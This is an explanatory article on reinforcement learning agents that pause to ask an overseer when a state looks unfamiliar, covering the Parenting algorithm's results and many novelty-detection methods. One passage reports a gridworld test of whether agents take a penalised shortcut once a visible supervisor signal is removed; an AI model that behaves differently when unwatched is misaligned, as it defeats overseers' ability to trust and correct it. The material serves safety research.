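# Reinforcement learning agents that pause for guidance in unfamiliar states

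## Why a learning agent might stop and ask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. Some agents estimate how much their current surroundings differ from what they have already met, and when the difference is large, they ask an overseer what to do before they act. The overseer, which papers also call a parent, mentor, expert, teacher or adviser, may be a human or another system. Each request is called a query, and the agent's query rate is the share of time steps on which it asks.

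Researchers have proposed agents that pause for guidance for work in which a single error can be irreversible, such as surgery and driving. But overseers have limited attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves them no work. The merit of a scheme therefore depends on how much each query improves safety.

### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation as far as it matters for what happens next. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy, often a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the agent's goal as the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards from a starting state s₀:

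V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions the policy picks, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A chess-playing agent may get a high reward for a win, a low one for a loss and none during the game. Nobody tells it which moves were good, so it has to try moves and see what happens.

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best so far, and explores when it tries another to learn from the result. The simplest way to mix the two is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. Murphy gives an example with two actions and a 10% chance of a random pick. The agent then takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time, whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. A softer rule, which weights each action by its estimated reward, takes the worse-looking action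 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. This rule is more sensible, but it depends on the estimates, and the agent has no experience on which to base an estimate for an action it has never taken.

None of this does any harm in a video game. *Trial without Error* (2017) says that researchers who train agents on Atari games do not care if the agents die millions of times while learning a game. But if the worse action is irreversible, an agent that takes it with a probability of 5% at every step has slightly less than an even chance of avoiding it for 14 steps, and about a 0.6% chance of avoiding it for 100.

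### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call an irreversible error a catastrophe. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, and nothing the agent can observe tells them apart. Trying an action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward.

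If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p in the world where action 1 leads to Heaven, and with probability p in the world where action 1 leads to Hell. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so every rule for choosing does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the two worlds. The agent finds out which world it is in only after acting, when it can no longer use the knowledge.

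The loss is also nearly as large as possible. Theorists measure it as regret, or how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, which here is the overseer's. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that lands in Hell when its overseer would have gone to Heaven has a regret of T − 1 over T time steps.

Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Some models reset the agent to the start at intervals. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious version compares the agent with the reference policy only on the states that the agent itself reaches. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an agent already in Hell counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad.

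A smaller body of work allows for catastrophes and gives the agent prior knowledge to avoid them, either the exact list of forbidden actions or a fully safe policy to fall back on (usually combined with resets). Both approaches assume that someone has already worked out what is safe where the agent will operate. That is reasonable in a factory cell that engineers know thoroughly, but such knowledge is scarce in unfamiliar surroundings.

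The remaining option is to let the agent ask. An overseer who knows where the two actions lead can resolve "Heaven or Hell" with one answer, and the agent learns about the bad action without having to take it. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where a suitable person is already available, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. The overseer may not need much skill. In the Atari experiments of *Trial without Error*, even a poor player could fill the role, because the human only had to recognize that a catastrophe was imminent and supply an action that averted it.

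However, a person can only spot an imminent catastrophe if they are watching when it comes. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains the agent to detect when it is stuck and request an intervention, so nobody has to monitor its whole training. The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states, but exploration will still lead it into some of them. Because it asks for help only after such a mistake, the method relies on a human who can still get it out. In "Heaven or Hell", that request would come one step too late. This section is concerned with methods in which the agent asks before making the mistake.

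An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its overseer's judgement, but the overseer would then be doing the job. Researchers therefore usually want an agent that performs nearly as well as its overseer while its query rate falls towards zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve both aims under certain assumptions, and an agent using the Parenting algorithm pauses less often with each question it asks. Plaut and colleagues would also like a cautious agent that learns without a mentor from bad but survivable experiences, as people become careful about food after serious food poisoning, but their present model does not cover this.

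### Why training in a laboratory is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel scenarios in the real world, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in them. They grant that the assumption of recoverable errors can hold in a laboratory. But an agent that makes its mistakes in a laboratory or simulator, where resets are easy, and is released only with a finished policy may still behave unpredictably after release.

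This problem is called distribution shift, which means that the situations an agent meets later differ from those in its training. An input unlike those in training is called out-of-distribution. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an introduction for lay readers, describes the difference as a gap between closed-world training and open-world use. In a board game the two worlds are the same, but on a public road an agent will eventually meet a kind of obstacle that was absent from its training.

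The shift is dangerous because a neural network returns an output for any input. According to Fraunhofer, a system built purely to make decisions does not detect that a situation is unknown and keeps issuing control commands as confidently as before. The network's reported confidence also gives little warning. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this with EfficientNet, an image classifier that got two test photographs wrong while reporting 83.14% certainty in "typewriter keyboard" for one and 87.63% in "stone wall" for the other. Both pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing such classifiers, so the errors did not require unusual images.

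The word "inevitably" here is supported by an argument rather than by measurements. That argument is weak for a narrow agent in a fixed environment, and the case for an agent that can ask gets stronger the more open its environment is. Laboratory training is still useful because it adds to what the agent already knows. The agent that Plaut and colleagues analyse starts with no data and learns only from its queries, and they expect that earlier data would considerably reduce the number of queries.

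### Ignorance and chance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. They compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

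The difference may not matter for a system that must answer at once, as they concede, because the odds are even whatever the cause. It starts to matter when the system can refuse or delay the decision, or reduce its uncertainty, as an agent that can pause and ask can. The agent's uncertainty in "Heaven or Hell" is purely epistemic because nothing about the two actions is random, so someone who knows the answer can remove it entirely. Asking about a truly random event doesn't improve the agent's prediction, although the overseer may know of an action that avoids the gamble.

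The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of object that overlap when the learner measures one feature, so telling them apart looks like a matter of chance, but that separate cleanly once it measures another. Something that looks random to an agent with one camera may therefore be predictable to an overseer who sees more. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently, and that two concepts cannot express everything people want them to.

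Textbook definitions often add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample that bears on when an agent should ask. All the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip. In another region, which the learner never visits, a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the label. The learner has one bit of uncertainty about that label, all of it epistemic, and no number of examples from the familiar region reduces it. A single observation from the unvisited region would eliminate it.

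Young also considers the case where the regions are not perfectly sealed off. If a share η of the data comes from the rarely visited region, the learner gets almost no information about it from n examples unless η is at least roughly 1/n. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 steps therefore remains close to unknown after 10,000 steps. Young's model is about prediction and has no overseer, but the problem has the same structure as "Heaven or Hell". This structure explains why more ordinary experience can't replace asking. The missing information has to come from another source, and the agent can ask an overseer without first taking the risky action.

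### From observation to query

The schemes differ a good deal in their details but share a loop, which the agent runs through at each time step:

1. The agent observes its present state.
2. It computes a novelty score, a number that rises as the state becomes less like those it has met before.
3. It compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the agent pauses and asks the overseer; otherwise it acts on its own policy.
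5. It learns from any answer, so that this state and others like it will count as familiar in future.

Plaut and colleagues use a distance as the score. The agent finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor for help if that state is too far away. An agent needs some measure of distance or similarity because, outside toy problems, it will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

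Each step can fail. The proof by Plaut and colleagues requires the agent to compute distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, a major open problem by their account. Even a perfect score would measure novelty, not the danger that the designer cares about. Fraunhofer calls the usual stopgap the "everything new is dangerous" assumption and illustrates its weakness with a robot that has learned to stack cubes and then meets a larger cube and a sphere. Both look new, but only the sphere is a problem the robot cannot handle. A threshold set too low makes the agent ask about every larger cube, and one set too high lets it go ahead with the sphere. The overseer may also give a bad answer, and an agent that applies an answer to states that are not really alike will stop asking too soon.

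Reinforcement learning also uses novelty scores like these for the opposite purpose, to encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. Murphy describes the exploration bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state. The algorithm adds this bonus to the ordinary reward, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar actions. In "Heaven or Hell", both untried actions would carry the full bonus, giving the agent more incentive to walk through one of the two doors. If an exploration score is too low, the agent overlooks something worth trying and training takes longer. When someone borrows that score to decide when an agent should stop and ask, the same error leads the agent to act without advice in a state it does not know.

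## The Parenting algorithm: a pause that becomes rarer with each question

Frye and Feige presented an early, explicit version of this idea in *Parenting: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Input* (February 2019). Their agent always asks for guidance when it enters surroundings where it has never asked before, and each answer makes it less likely to ask there again. The name comes from a loose comparison with raising children. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a summary by Faculty, the company behind the paper, compares the pause to a parent saying "no" to a toddler, and later feedback to a talk with an older child about something the child has already done.

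Frye and Feige designed the algorithm for settings where people already understand the dangers, since an overseer who cannot tell which action is fatal can give the agent little help. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where the agent moves one cell at a time on a grid. DeepMind had built these gridworlds to test for known safety problems, such as dangerous exploration and irreversible damage.

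### What happens at each step

The agent first looks at the four cells next to it, which make up its local region. Two places on the board count as the same region if their neighbouring cells hold the same things. The agent then looks up f, the number of queries it has already made in that region, and pauses with probability

P(pause) = (p_guid)^f

where p_guid is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets in advance. There is no fixed threshold. The quantity on the right is a novelty score that starts at 1 and shrinks with each query, and the agent pauses with exactly that probability. Only queries count towards f. An agent that has walked through a region a hundred times since its last question there is just as likely to pause as it was on the first of those visits.

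When the agent pauses, it draws two actions from its policy and offers them to the overseer, who can pick one, say that either is acceptable, or reject both. The agent can therefore find out that an action is fatal by proposing it. *Trial without Error* points out that an agent learning only by trial and error would first have to take that action or a similar one.

Because the two actions come from the agent's own policy, the overseer mostly judges actions the agent was likely to take. If the agent would take one action 90% of the time, at least 99% of pairs will include it. But an unlikely, fatal action may not come up for several queries.

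The answers then train the policy. Frye and Feige call their method direct policy learning, because it treats the policy itself as a prediction of what the overseer will choose. In the standard form for a choice between two options, the predicted probability that the overseer prefers action a to action b in state s is

q = π(a|s) / ( π(a|s) + π(b|s) )

and the cross-entropy loss for one answer is

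L = −[ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ]

Here y is 1 if the overseer picks a, 0 if the overseer picks b, and ½ if either will do. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 10% to a and 30% to b, so that q is 0.25. If the overseer picks a, the loss is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). Once a is three times as likely as b, the loss falls to 0.29. If the overseer accepts either, the loss is lowest when the two are equally likely.

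A rejection of both actions is harder to learn from. The ratio q stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor, so a loss of this form cannot by itself teach the agent that both actions were bad. The rejection still stops the agent from taking either one.

A more common approach fits a model of the reward to the overseer's preferences, then trains the agent to maximize that reward. Frye and Feige avoid this approach because preferences between clips of equal length don't determine the model's zero point. Subtracting one point from every step lowers both clips' totals equally, so the shifted model fits the preferences just as well. But the shift can change which path is best when paths differ in length. In their example, the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for irreversible damage on the way. A damaging path of five steps scores 0 and a safe path of seven steps scores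 +1. After the shift, the damaging path scores −5 and the safe one −6, so an agent trained on the shifted model would choose the damaging path. A designer can tune the zero point by experiment, but would have to do so again for each new task, and some of the experiments would be unsafe.

The agent also asks about its past behaviour. It records clips, shows the overseer two at a time, and trains its policy on which one the overseer prefers. The clips start at one step long and grow one step at a time, a process Frye and Feige call maturation. The overseer judges a clip of T steps by r₀ + … + r_{T−1} + V_p(s_T), which is the rewards in the clip plus what the overseer would expect to earn by taking over at the end of it. With one-step clips, the agent learns the best single move before such a handover. With two-step clips, it learns the best two moves, and so on. Frye and Feige prove that, if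 the answers are perfect, this is equivalent to value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy, so the agent can outperform its overseer. They tested this in a garden where the overseer's own policy, walking clockwise and watering whatever was dry, yielded about two waterings in ten steps. After 1,000 queries at each clip length from one to four, the agent scored close to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which scored above five.

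### How quickly the questions thin out

On a first visit f is 0, and any number to the power of 0 is 1, so the agent always asks. After that, how often it asks depends on p_guid.

| Queries already made in the region | Chance of a pause at p_guid = 0.5 | Chance of a pause at p_guid = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
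| 50 | practically 0 | 61% |

If the chance of a pause is p, the agent needs 1/p visits on average to reach its next query. At p_guid = 0.5, the first query takes one visit, the second two more, the third four more, and the tenth 512 more. Ten queries in one region take 1,023 visits on average, and the agent doesn't ask for guidance on 1,013 of them. At p_guid = 0.99, ten queries take about 10.5 visits.

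Over a million visits to one region, the agent would ask about 20 times at 0.5 and about 920 times at 0.99. The query rate falls towards zero in both cases, as researchers want, but the agent never stops asking altogether because the chance of a pause never reaches zero. The schedule does not depend on danger or on what the agent has learned. Questions become rarer as quickly at the edge of a cliff as in the middle of a field, and a region counts as equally familiar whether the last answer settled what to do there or barely changed the policy.

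### Deaths with and without the pause

The clearest test of the pause was in the Unsafe Exploration gridworld, where the agent dies if it steps into water. Frye and Feige ran each of four methods 1,000 times, training from scratch until each agent learned the optimal policy, and counted the deaths and queries during training. One method, direct policy learning on its own, used feedback on clips without any pause.

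| Method | Deaths in training | Queries before acting | Queries about clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Clip feedback only | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Parenting, p_guid = 0.5 | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Parenting, p_guid = 0.99 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across the 1,000 runs.

Clip feedback alone cut deaths from 2,300, for the ordinary agent with no overseer, to 47, so pausing doesn't account for most of that drop. Its effect is clearer when comparing agents that received about the same amount of help. The agent that used 51 queries after the fact died 47 times, while the one that used 49 queries before acting died 0.6 times on average, or nearly 80 times less often. Even the agent with the laxer setting, which used only 31 queries, had about a third of the deaths of the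 agent that learned only from clips.

Timing accounts for much of this. An agent that learns only from clips acts on an untrained policy, and the overseer can warn it about the water only once there is a clip to judge. Pausing also changes which states the overseer sees, because the agent takes its first question in every region to someone who knows the answer. Both effects come from asking when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, and the experiment does not separate them.

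In the table, going from the lax setting to the cautious one took 18 more queries in total and prevented about 14 deaths, or roughly 0.8 deaths per additional query. That is a good rate if a death is serious and a query takes only a second to answer. The rate applies only to this gridworld and this part of the schedule, and further queries could prevent at most the remaining 0.6 deaths.

When an error is irreversible, the chance of finishing training without a death is more useful to know than the average number of deaths. The gridworld lets an agent start again after it drowns, which is how one agent can die 47 times. If deaths occurred independently at an average of 0.6 per run, about 45% of the cautious agents died at least once. The reported spread of 0.8 fits that assumption well. A 45% chance of an irreversible error would be unacceptable for a surgical robot. At the lax setting, with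 an average of 15 deaths, practically no agent would have survived training.

The cautious agent was also supervised for most of its training. At p_guid = 0.99, 49 queries take about 63 steps on average if they all fall in one region, and fewer if they are spread over several, so the agent must have asked on more than three-quarters of its steps. It needed few answers because the task was small and it learned quickly. The result is good evidence that about 50 well-timed answers can teach an agent to avoid the water, but weaker evidence that an agent can stay safe while asking rarely.

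### Why agents still die after asking on every first visit

If the overseer makes no mistakes, the first visit to a region is safe, so the deaths at p_guid = 0.5 must come from later visits, when the agent treats the region as partly familiar but has not yet learned how to behave there.

Suppose an agent stands beside water for the first time, and its untrained policy gives each of its four moves a probability of 25%. It pauses and draws two moves. About half the time, neither leads into the water, so the overseer approves a dry move and the agent learns nothing directly about the fatal one. The count for the region still goes up. On the next visit, the agent has a 50% chance of not pausing and, if its policy has hardly changed, a 25% chance of then stepping into the water, which makes the risk on that visit 12.5%. At p_guid = 0.99, the risk would be 0.25%.

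The gap widens on later visits. At 0.5, the agent passes through the region without asking an average of once between its first and second queries, three times between its second and third, and seven times between its third and fourth. If the overseer's answers have not made the fatal move very unlikely by then, the agent has many chances to take it. A death can't correct the policy until a clip of it reaches the overseer, because the agent learns only from the overseer's answers.

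Counting by local region may add to the problem. An answer given at one end of the shore raises the count for every place with the same four neighbours, but the policy network takes more of the board as input and may not generalise the answer to the other end. The agent would then treat a place as familiar even though its policy there is still poor. Lowering the count would address both causes, for instance by counting an answer towards f only once the policy agrees with it.

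### Whether earlier lessons carry over

The overseer's work would never end if every new environment required a full set of questions. Frye and Feige imagine a manufacturer that trains household robots in many simulated and real rooms, so that customers have little left to teach. They tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner where the agent can't get it out, an irreversible change like breaking a vase.

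The researchers generated random versions of this world, each with one goal, one box and any number of walls, and discarded those that the agent could solve after ordinary training in mazes. They set aside 10 of the remaining 50 worlds for testing. Some agents went straight from the mazes to the test worlds, while others first received an overseer's guidance in 20 or 40 of the other worlds. Across 10,000 trials in each condition, agents with more guidance beforehand needed fewer queries to reach the optimal policy in the test worlds.

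This is encouraging for the overseer's workload, because the agent had evidently learned something more general than a list of routes. However, the same generator produced the practice and test worlds, so the shift between them was mild. The experiment also measured the number of queries, and an agent may make fewer of them either because its policy is already right or because it recognizes local regions from practice, whether or not the same action is safe there. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the boxes that ended up in corners.

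The box world shows how the second case could arise. Whether a push is reversible depends on what lies on the far side of the box, but the agent sees only its four neighbouring cells. A box beside a corner and a box in open space can therefore belong to the same region. After several harmless pushes in open space, an agent at p_guid = 0.5 would seldom pause before an irreversible one.

Another test shows distribution shift on a small scale. In this gridworld, red bars at the sides of the board indicate that a supervisor is watching, and a shortcut carries a penalty only while the bars are present. Frye and Feige removed the bars after the agents had made 50 queries with them present. None of 100 agents took the shortcut. Parenting attaches no signal to the supervisor's departure, so the agents had no reason to learn to misbehave when unsupervised. But in 4 of the 100 trials, the agent ran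 into a wall because the missing bars had changed its input enough to disrupt its policy. A count based on four neighbouring cells could easily miss a change at the edge of the board.

### The overseer, the world and the count

The overseer in these experiments was a program that computed its answers from the true rewards and the value of the state each action led to, so it never approved a fatal action by mistake, as a human might. If all 49 queries included a fatal option and the overseer approved it 1% of the time, the agent would die about 0.5 more times per run, which would nearly double the total deaths at the cautious setting. The gridworld also stays still while the agent waits for an answer, whereas in traffic other cars would keep moving.

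The size of the world matters even more, because the schedule limits repeated questions within a region but not the number of regions, and each new region requires at least one query. If cells come in four kinds, four neighbours can form at most 4⁴ = 256 different regions. Looking at all eight surrounding cells would help the agent see past some boxes, but it could then face up to 4⁸ = 65,536 regions.

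Frye and Feige keep this number down by using a small local region. The garden used to test maturation has 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of dry and watered plants, and an agent that counted each combination separately would start from zero again whenever a plant dried out. But even a local count works only if the agent sees exactly the same region again. With camera images, f would stay at 0 and the agent would ask at every step, so larger state spaces need a score based on distance or similarity.

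Faculty acknowledged in June 2019 that it still had to test whether Parenting scales to more complex environments and whether it uses human input efficiently enough to be practical. In *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar, Du and colleagues (2023) cite Parenting as a way to use human feedback for safe exploration, but consider the human labour needed in complex real-world applications prohibitive. They give no measurement of that labour, though the arithmetic of regions also suggests it would be high. They propose that the robot explain its behaviour when it asks a question, and that the human be able to question the robot about how it makes decisions. They expect this two-way communication to reduce the time people have to spend.

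Other researchers have tried from the outset to minimize demands on the overseer's time. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) present a model for safe learning from human input that aims to limit "bother cost", the burden of repeated queries. The model learns from people's justifications as well as their preferences. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested it with human participants as well as in simulation, whereas Parenting's results rest on a programmed overseer. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) examines whether asking for help in unfamiliar situations is useful outside a simple gridworld. It reports that a supervisor's help consistently improved agents' performance in the video game CoinRun.

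## How an agent measures unfamiliarity

The count in Parenting fails in most environments because their states almost never repeat exactly. Agents that play video games often take greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, and the number of possible images of that size has nearly 17,000 digits. Even a simulated moon lander whose state is eight numbers practically never has the same position, speed and tilt twice.

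Rounding the numbers makes states repeat, but it still leaves too many possible states to help much. Six of the lander's eight numbers are continuous and the other two record whether each leg touches the ground, so ten bins per continuous number give four million combinations. A simulated four-legged robot with 28 readings would have 10²⁸ combinations with ten bins each. Coarser bins reduce the number, but they can group a cliff edge with the safe ground beside it.

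Researchers therefore use novelty scores that are lower when the agent has experienced similar states. A score fitted to every state the agent visited in training measures whether the policy had a chance to learn there. If the score is fitted only to states where the overseer answered, it measures how much advice the agent has had, as Parenting's f does. An agent can compute some scores as soon as it observes a state, but others compare a prediction with the result of an action, so the agent has to act first.

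### Densities and distances

A density model learns from past states how probable each state is. To get a pseudo-count from it, the agent notes the probability ρ that the model gives the present state, trains the model on that state once, and notes the new probability ρ′. With an ordinary table of counts, a state seen N times in n steps would have ρ = N/n before and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1) after. Solving these equations for N gives

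N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is 99. The pseudo-count has the same unit as Parenting's f and could replace f in the pause formula, provided the model trains only on states where the agent has asked for guidance. At p_guid = 0.5, an agent with a pseudo-count of 0.3 would have an 81% chance of pausing.

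Pseudo-counts fail when the density model generalises too far. If a thousand visits to open ground also raise the probability the model assigns to a cliff edge, the pseudo-count for the edge will overstate the agent's experience there.

Kernel density estimation skips the extra training step. It places a small bump K of width h on each of n stored states, adds the bumps up at the present state s, and takes the negative logarithm, so that a low density gives a high score:

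p(s) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) · Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ) / h), with score = −log p(s)

Here d is the number of readings in a state. If h is too small, everything between the stored states looks new, and if it is too large, almost nothing does. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for novelty scores, notes that the method also gets worse as d grows. The Mahalanobis distance, a related method that takes less computation, measures how far a state lies from the average familiar state, scaled by how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. It assumes that familiar states form one roughly elliptical cloud. If they form two clusters, the empty space between them scores as the most familiar.

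The agent can also store past states and use the distance to the nearest one:

score(s) = minᵢ ‖φ(s) − φ(sᵢ)‖

where φ is whatever representation the designer chooses. This is the score in the proofs by Plaut and colleagues, applied there to states where the mentor recommended the same action. A small case shows how much depends on φ. Suppose a self-driving car describes a state by the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. It has stored state A (30 m, 20 m/s) and state B (50 m, 25 m/s). It then meets C (42 m, 22 m/s), which is ordinary traffic, and D (30 m, 14 m/s), where the car ahead is braking.

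| New state | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, ordinary traffic | √(12² + 2²) = 12.2 | √(8² + 3²) = 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| D, car ahead braking | √(0² + 6²) = 6.0 | √(20² + 11²) = 22.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 7, the agent would ask for guidance in the ordinary traffic but keep driving behind the braking car. The last column divides each gap by 10 m and each speed by 2 m/s, the assumed typical variation of each. This rescaling alone makes D nearly twice as novel as C.

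Simple rescaling does not fix the method when there are many readings. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) cites earlier work which found that almost any technique based on proximity degrades in high-dimensional spaces, where the data are sparse. Compressing the states into fewer dimensions can help, but the compression then determines which differences between states count.

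### Counting the steps between states

For worlds too complex for their count, Frye and Feige proposed a score based on how many steps separate two states. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) introduced this score as an exploration bonus in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. One network, E, turns each image into a short vector. Another, C, takes two of these vectors and estimates the probability that an agent can get from one image to the other within k steps. The training data come from the agent's own history. Pairs of images at most k steps apart are positive examples, and pairs much further apart are negative ones.

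The agent keeps a memory of vectors e₁, …, e_M, compares the present vector e with each of them, and computes

b = α(β − F(C(e₁, e), …, C(e_M, e)))

where α and β are constants and F combines the comparisons into one number. When b exceeds a threshold, the agent adds the state to its memory. The obvious choice for F is the maximum, since one nearby memory should make a state familiar. But if C wrongly reports "reachable" in 1% of comparisons, an agent with 200 memories will find at least one false match 87% of the time. Savinov and colleagues found that the 90th percentile worked better in practice. With 200 memories, this means that about 20 of them must be within reach before a state counts as familiar. They wipe the memory after each episode, which keeps that requirement manageable. An agent that stored a lifetime of answers would find nearly every state new.

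A more serious weakness of using the score to trigger questions is that a state can be a few steps from a known one and still be dangerous. In Parenting's water world, the shore is one step from dry land the agent already knows, so a reachability score would let it approach the water without asking. The training pairs also ignore direction. The top and bottom of a cliff count as a positive example in either order, even though the agent can fall in one step and may have no way back. The network also needs experience before it is useful. In one version, Savinov and colleagues collected it with 2.5 million random actions, each repeated four times, which is acceptable only in a harmless or simulated world.

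### Networks fitted to familiar states

Random network distillation needs no stored states. The designer creates a network f with random weights and never changes it, then trains another network g to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent meets. The novelty score is the remaining error:

score(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The outputs of f are arbitrary targets for g to learn, and g tends to predict them well on states like those in its training and badly on others. The method typically fails when g generalises and matches f on states it was not trained on, which gives an unfamiliar state a low score. The score also has no natural unit, so 0.2 may be high in one task and low in another.

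A one-class detector learns a boundary around normal data without any examples of abnormal data. Deep SVDD, which researchers have tested as a trigger for help requests in CoinRun, trains a network φ to map every familiar state close to a fixed point c, and scores a new state by its distance from c, ‖φ(s) − c‖². A network that ignores its input and always outputs c would meet this training goal perfectly but detect nothing, so designers restrict the network, for example by removing the constant terms from its layers. Training the restricted network to map familiar states close together can still remove some differences that matter later.

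An autoencoder compresses a state and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error serves as the score. Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies reconstruction error to actions, using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. It treats an action as unfamiliar if the action's error exceeds that of 99% of known samples. Detection was nearly perfect when the test actions had a lot of added noise and weaker when they had less. An agent can compute a score like this for an action it is considering, so it would have the score in time to ask a question.

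### Disagreement between predictors

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job on different samples of the data and from different starting weights. Where data are plentiful, they should reach similar conclusions. Given a state and a proposed action, each of M models predicts the next state, and the score is the variance of the predictions around their mean:

score = (1/M) · Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

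Suppose three models each predict the speed of the car ahead one second from now. In familiar traffic they predict 19, 20 and 21 m/s. The mean is 20 and the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. In fog they predict 12, 20 and 25 m/s, so the mean is 19 and the score is (49 + 1 + 36)/3 = 28.7. But if all three have learned the same mistake and predict 20 m/s when the car ahead is about to stop, the score is 0.

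Monte Carlo dropout measures unfamiliarity with a single network. Each time the network runs, it switches off a random selection of its units, and the variance over several runs is the score. This avoids training several models, but the variance depends partly on the fraction of units the designer chose to switch off, and all the runs use one set of trained weights, so they can easily make the same error. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared three uncertainty methods in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs best and varied less from one environment to another.

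### Checking a prediction against the outcome

A dynamics model predicts what an action will lead to, and a large error suggests that the world is not as the agent learned it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built one from an ensemble of five networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state, so it can represent chance as well as a best guess. The agent takes an action, the method draws 200 possible outcomes from each network, and it compares all 1,000 with what happened. In the version that Mittag and colleagues tested, the score is the error of the closest one:

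score = min over all draws of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖²

Taking the minimum prevents false alarms in a noisy world, because one good guess in a thousand is enough for a low score. But it also lets a very uncertain ensemble score well. If the car in the fog is travelling at 24 m/s, the models' central predictions miss by 12, 4 and 1 m/s, so the minimum squared error is 1. The situation therefore looks almost normal by the closest-draw score but highly unfamiliar by the models' disagreement.

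Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, published at the ICML conference in 2025, tried to remove the threshold that other methods need. They used DreamerV2, an agent that builds a compact model of its world from images. At each step the model holds a summary h of the history, receives an image x, and forms a distribution over a code z for the present situation. The method flags a step as novel when this inequality fails:

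KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)) ≤ KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)) − KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how much the image changed what the model expected from the history. The right side measures how much better the model does with the image alone than with no information. In an ordinary step, the left side might be 2 and the right side 30 − 5 = 25. After a sudden change, the left side might be 40 and the right side 30 − 20 = 10, so the agent would flag the step as novel. If the right side is negative, the step is always novel, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be below zero.

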